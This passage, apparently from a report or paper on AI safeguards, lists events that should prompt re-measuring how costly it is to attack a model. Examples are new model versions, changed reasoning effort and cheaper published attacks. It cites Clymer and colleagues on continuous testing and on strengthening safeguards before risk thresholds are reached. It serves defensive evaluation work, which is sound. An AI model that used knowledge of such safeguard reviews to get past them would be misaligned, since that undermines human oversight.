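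Some events should trigger a new measurement before that date, such as a new version of the model, a change to its default reasoning effort, a published attack that costs less than the stated price, or a large fall in the price of the models that attackers use. Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend testing continuously while the model is in use and committing to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk reaches the threshold.
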